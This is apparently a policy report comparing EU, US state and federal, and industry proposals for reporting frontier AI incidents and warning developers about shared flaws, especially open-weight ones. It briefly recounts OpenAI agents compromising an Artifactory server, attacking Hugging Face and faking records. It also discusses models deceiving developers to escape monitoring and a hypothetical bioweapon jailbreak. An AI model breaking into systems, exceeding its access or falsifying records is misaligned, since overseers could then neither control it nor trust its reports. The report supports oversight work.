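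Proposed laws could widen the separation. A bipartisan House draft would have US agencies work with "like-minded governments" on AI standards, research and cybersecurity practices, but it expressly excludes China, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Such limits may protect sensitive technology, but they also make it less likely that a warning will reach Moonshot or Z.AI before either publishes its next weights, which people in the United States can then download.

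Developers can still get safety information from published work and independent testers. UK AISI and the US government's CAISI tested Kimi K3 and published their assessment, which Moonshot can use without contacting a US competitor. US developers can read the risk framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI. Publication is too slow for an urgent flaw, but an independent tester could privately warn Moonshot about a flaw in Kimi without disclosing anything about Claude. The warning would need only enough detail for Moonshot to reproduce the flaw, and Moonshot and Anthropic would not have to settle their dispute over distillation first.

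## Legal reporting duties and proposals for a common disclosure body

The European Union and California already require frontier developers to report serious incidents to an authority by a set deadline, and New York will do so from January 2027. A developer may therefore have to tell a government about a danger even if it would rather not tell competitors. None of these laws requires the authority to warn other developers, so a company whose model has the same weakness may never receive the information.

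### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models and places the heaviest duties on those whose models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must assess and reduce their models' risks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

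The Act's open-source exemption removes only some of the lighter duties. A provider that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a frontier open-weight model has the same duty to report serious incidents as Anthropic or OpenAI. Some open-weight models without systemic risk might not qualify either, because a licence with conditions like Moonshot's may be too restrictive to count as free and open-source.

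Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Mistral, whose leading models have open weights, signed it in 2025. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, signatories must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how severe the incident is. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and the company's response.

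Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and companies that build on their models a clear way to report problems. This part of the Code may matter most for open-weight developers, because they depend on hosts and outside researchers to learn of misuse.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Before releasing or modifying such a model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic-risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They share these assessments with the state's Office of Emergency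 Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, according to the legislative digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, so a researcher or competitor could report an incident involving someone else's model.

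The law defines these incidents narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that would help someone make a weapon is therefore not an incident until harm results.

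New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Neither state's law exempts open-weight models. California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing its weights.

Chinese developers have separate duties at home. The Future of Life Institute explains that rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI services to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary, and report the content and any misuse by users to the authorities. These rules mainly address content, not catastrophic risk. Z.AI told the institute that it also keeps 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular dangers and can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide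 within 12 hours, though it can do this only for models it serves itself.

### How open release changes the duty in practice

Although the EU and California apply the same incident rules to both kinds of frontier model, the rules will probably produce fewer reports about open-weight ones. One reason is the computing threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses to process it. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Suppose an open-weight developer trains a model that uses 60 billion parameters per token, on 40 trillion tokens:

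6 × 60 billion × 40 trillion = 1.44 × 10²⁵

The EU would presume that this model has systemic risk. In California, the developer would have no duty to report anything, because it would have used about one seventh of the computing power that brings a model under SB 53. A company that trains more efficiently or has fewer chips can stay below that threshold with a model nearly as capable as those above it.

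The other reason is that reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI can discover from its own records that someone has used its model in an attack, which starts the deadline. Moonshot may never find out that someone used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 in an attack, and then it breaks no rule by not reporting it. An authority that compared the number of reports might wrongly conclude that Kimi was safer. The EU Code's duty to search outside sources reduces this difference, but the search will find only incidents that somebody has already noticed and connected with the model.

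Publishing a model's weights also removes theft of the weights as a possible incident, because anyone may then download them. The rules on unauthorised access therefore protect an open-weight model only before its release.

### Where the reports go

California law allows the state's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

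Other developers are not among the recipients. If Anthropic reported an incident in January, Z.AI might learn from a later summary that some company had lost control of some model, but the summary would not tell it whether its GLM models had the same fault. The EU's reporting duty has the same gap, because companies report to the AI Office, which is not obliged to inform their competitors.

There is a good case for keeping full reports confidential. They may contain attack methods, and companies might write less candid reports if rivals could read them. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) separates reporting to authorities from sharing among companies partly for this reason. But an authority could keep a report confidential and still send affected developers a short warning, as organizations that coordinate the disclosure of software flaws have done for decades.

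### The US pre-release review

The federal government has no general reporting law for frontier AI, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of advanced models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models.

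The order does not distinguish open-weight from API-served models, but the framework that officials presented to AI companies on 4 August does. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the framework, reports that the voluntary review covers only closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. These would probably include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials also told companies that open-weight models from Chinese competitors would not face testing, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The government could review open-weight models later if their abilities jumped. Outsiders cannot check the framework's exact terms because the White House had no plans to publish it (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

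The exemption covers open-weight models, for which a test before release is most useful because their developers cannot restrict access afterwards. Under these rules, OpenAI's strongest API-served models would go through the review, but a successor to gpt-oss would not.

Supporters of the exemption can reply that the best open-weight models are still some months behind, so the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities first. It can also download an open-weight model without anyone's permission, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, favours a "flexible" structure that encourages companies and government to share information, and argues that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. These are reasons to keep the review quick and voluntary, but they do not justify leaving an open-weight developer out of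 a voluntary test that could warn it in time.

The order allows agencies to share their assessments of models' cyber abilities with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". If officials used this power broadly, they could tell Meta or Nvidia which abilities had appeared in the latest closed models and how to test for them. But the wording may mean only that agencies can tell each developer about its own model.

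### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The US government had already proposed a more general channel in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share intelligence about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, through which members warn each other about cyberattacks.

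The closest existing counterpart to a common disclosure body is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June 2026 order created. It collects reports of software vulnerabilities found by AI, checks the reports, removes duplicates and helps get the vulnerabilities fixed. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it sends out the findings through VINCE, a coordination platform run from Carnegie Mellon University. Participation is voluntary. Cairncross said the participants include developers of open-source AI models, but did not name them (The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*).

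Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find in other software. If Claude discovered a hole in a hospital's database software, for example, Gold Eagle could get the details to the company that makes it. The clearinghouse has no obvious role in handling jailbreaks, which are flaws in the models themselves, even if Anthropic discovered a new one that worked on both Claude and Kimi. But it already has much of what a channel for model flaws would need, including staff who check reports and an established way to contact several companies in confidence. Extending it might be quicker than building a new centre, though it would need specialists in biology and chemistry to judge the most dangerous jailbreaks.

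### Early warnings about dangerous capabilities

Developers could report a dangerous capability when they first discover it, before any incident occurs. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which models the law covered and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. It would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

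Seven days would be fast enough to help open-weight developers, whose models lag by several months, but under the bill as Moran describes it, the information goes only to the government.

A 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, would have developers and others who find dangerous capabilities report them to a coordinator, which would pass the important reports to people who could defend against those capabilities. This is closer to what an open-weight developer needs, but it is designed mainly for government agencies and defenders. A competitor about to publish a similar model would get the reports only if it also counted as a defender.

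Any reporting scheme needs a workable definition of what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical markup of a proposed federal framework, points out that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even weapons-related abilities. It compares the problem with a law Congress passed in 2022 on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. A list of concrete examples, revised every few months, might work better than another attempt at a complete definition.

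### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It would create a new under secretary at the Commerce Department to receive reports and write detailed rules. It would also sort developers into three tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

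| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly audit, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

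A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The duty would cover only incidents involving the developer's own models, although anyone could report other incidents voluntarily.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident is broader than California's, because unauthorised access to weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents caused no deaths or injuries, so the California law probably did not require a report unless the agents' faked records counted as dangerous deception. Under the bill, OpenAI might have had to report a loss of control when it found, on 5 July 2026, that its agents had compromised the Artifactory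 server. The deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began. A report could have led officials to ask why the tests were continuing, but the bill would not have required them to warn Hugging Face.

#### What it would mean for open weights

Under the bill, publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification." If the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer must publish a new report before or at the time of the release. This would affect companies that serve a model by API before releasing its weights. If Kimi K3 was above the computing threshold, Moonshot would have had to publish one report when it launched the API and probably another by the time it released the weights. The second report would have to include the results of any further risk assessment. The developer could no longer rely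 on tests of the API version, with its filters on, to describe the risks of the downloadable version.

The bill also limits the marginal-risk argument that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in a similar form from other sources, but only if those sources are not foundation models. A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but apparently not another company's open-weight model. The definition of weapons help is less clear because it covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and a court might decide that help from a downloadable model is publicly available.

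The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models. This restriction matters most for open-weight developers with few chips, because they have the strongest reason to train efficiently.

#### Confidentiality and enforcement

Only officials with a specific need to know could see the incident reports, though state attorneys general could choose to receive them. From 2028, the under secretary would report anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents to Congress and the president each year. As in California, other developers would learn that a type of incident had occurred but not which models to check.

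The government could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation. In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and disobeying would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Earlier powers would be even more valuable for open-weight models, since the last useful time to intervene is before release.

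The bill, which has not become law, would replace state rules on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. A single federal deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that parts of the wider AI package could be combined for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

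### Standards bodies funded by industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the rules would cover frontier-class models from any country, whether open or closed. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

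Hassabis included open models because he expects the danger from them to grow. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have advanced cyber abilities and much graver biological and nuclear ones. His plan would cover the models that the White House exempted three weeks later. It would also give Moonshot a reason to cooperate, since US hosts and businesses could keep running its models if the models passed the tests. A ban would be much less effective against individuals, who could download the weights from abroad.

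The other two leading companies have proposed different authorities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block an unsafe model from the start, like the regulator that approves aircraft, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States that would certify countries and companies (Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*). All three plans would have outsiders test frontier models. Published accounts of the plans focus on whether a model may be released and describe no procedure for warning one developer about a flaw found in another's model. A body that tested every company's models would be best placed to notice flaws that their models share.

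Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The Information reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working group was then still considering candidates for chief executive.

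Its standard for incident reports could greatly improve sharing. If every report used the same format and listed the other models that showed the same fault, any recipient could work out whom to warn. The companies have not said who would receive the reports or what would happen to a developer that ignored the standards.

| Proposal | Scope | Trigger | Recipient | Confidentiality | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
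| AI information-sharing centre | AI security threats | A participant chooses to share | Operators of critical infrastructure | Not settled | Voluntary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Models chosen by Commerce | Dangerous capability, breach or incident | Commerce, within 7 days | Unclear | Legal duty; penalties unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, open or closed | Critical safety incident | Commerce, within 72 hours | Need-to-know access; yearly anonymised account | Fines up to $1 million a day |
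| Hassabis' standards body | Frontier-class models, open or closed, from any country | A planned release | The body's testers | Unclear | Voluntary at first, then access to the US market |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not yet written | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### Would the largest companies write the rules?

The main objection to an industry body is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the regulator to suit themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts that certification would require, as Axios notes, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to get certified. A $10 million certification process would take 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, and 10% for one earning $100 million. Cohere's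 Aidan Gomez, who has raised this objection, calls the leading US companies a "cartel" but accepts that AI needs guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Capture can also make a regulator too lenient towards the companies that fund it. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labelled no brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained that power, although public information suggested that at least 13 deserved the label. The firm advises people in lawsuits over investments, so it has an interest in the subject. Even so, the example suggests that an AI standards body might be too lenient towards Google, but it provides little evidence about whether the body would be harsh on Mistral.

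Hassabis' plan partly addresses the objection. Most of the board would be independent, and the open-source community would have representatives on it. The rules would apply only to frontier-class models, so most small developers would never need a test. A 30-day delay for every frontier model would also leave the gap between API-served and open-weight releases about the same. However, the board would have to approve the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, and open developers would have too few seats to block a benchmark that favored their competitors.

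The planned Standards Authority would address this objection less well, because it would lack the government oversight that was supposed to keep the companies honest. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the research non-profit LawZero, wants a clear timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory rules, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. The FRONTIER Act would address the objection better, because the government would license verifiers independent of the AI industry, and the most expensive duties would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. Few companies that rely on open weights are likely to be that large, although Amazon, Meta and Nvidia would be.

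The objection is strong against tests that a developer must pay for and pass before publishing a model. It is much weaker against a requirement that authorities share warnings, because receiving a warning costs a small developer almost nothing and it has fewer testers of its own. Open developers have more to lose from being left out of such an exchange. A new body could therefore start by passing on warnings and approve models later, if governments and developers could agree on fair tests.

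### One weakness in two companies' models

Suppose Developer A serves its model by API, and its testers discover a jailbreak that gets the model to help with a biological weapon. They find that it also works on an open-weight model that Developer B, a competitor, has already released. As far as A knows, nobody has misused the jailbreak. Both models are above the computing thresholds.

| Law or proposal | Who learns of it, and when | Who must act |
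|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably nobody, because no serious incident has occurred. After one, the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | A must reduce the risk from its own model. B has the same duty but may not know of the flaw |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody, until harm makes it a critical safety incident. Then the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Nobody has to warn B |
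| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably nobody before an incident. Then the state, within 72 hours | Nobody has to warn B |
| US voluntary review | The government, if A's model is under review and A or the testers raise the matter. The review concentrates on cyber abilities | Nobody; B's model is exempt |
| Gold Eagle or an AI information-sharing centre | Gold Eagle's remit is software flaws. A centre could alert its members as soon as A chose to report | Nobody |
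| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce within 7 days, if the jailbreak reveals a reportable capability | The bill as described sets no duty to warn B |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody, unless an incident occurs or a verifier refers an imminent risk. Either report is due within 72 hours | A or B, if the commerce secretary issues an order |
| Hassabis' standards body | The testers, if they find the flaw in the weeks before a release | A may have to fix its model. B's copies are already public |
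| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Depends on standards that do not yet exist | Unknown |

Nothing in the table guarantees that B will hear about the jailbreak. If someone then used B's model in an attack, B would have to report the incident once it learned that its model was involved. A would have no such duty, because the incident did not concern its model, so officials might have to investigate without help from the company that understood the flaw best.

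Lawmakers could fix much of this by adding two requirements to the existing proposals. A developer would have to report any severe weakness it confirms in another company's model, even if no one has exploited it. The authority would then have to send the other company a redacted warning within a fixed time, perhaps 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act already lets the under secretary decide what further information incident reports must contain, so officials could ask for a list of other affected models without a new law. Officials would need clearer permission to warn the other company, because the bill gives access only to personnel with a need to know.

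B should also have to tell the authority whether it had reproduced the flaw, warned the main hosts and changed the tests for its next model. If a Chinese developer ignored a US authority's request, the authority could send the warning directly to hosts in the United States. In the meantime, none of these laws prevents A from writing to B on the day A's testers find the jailbreak.
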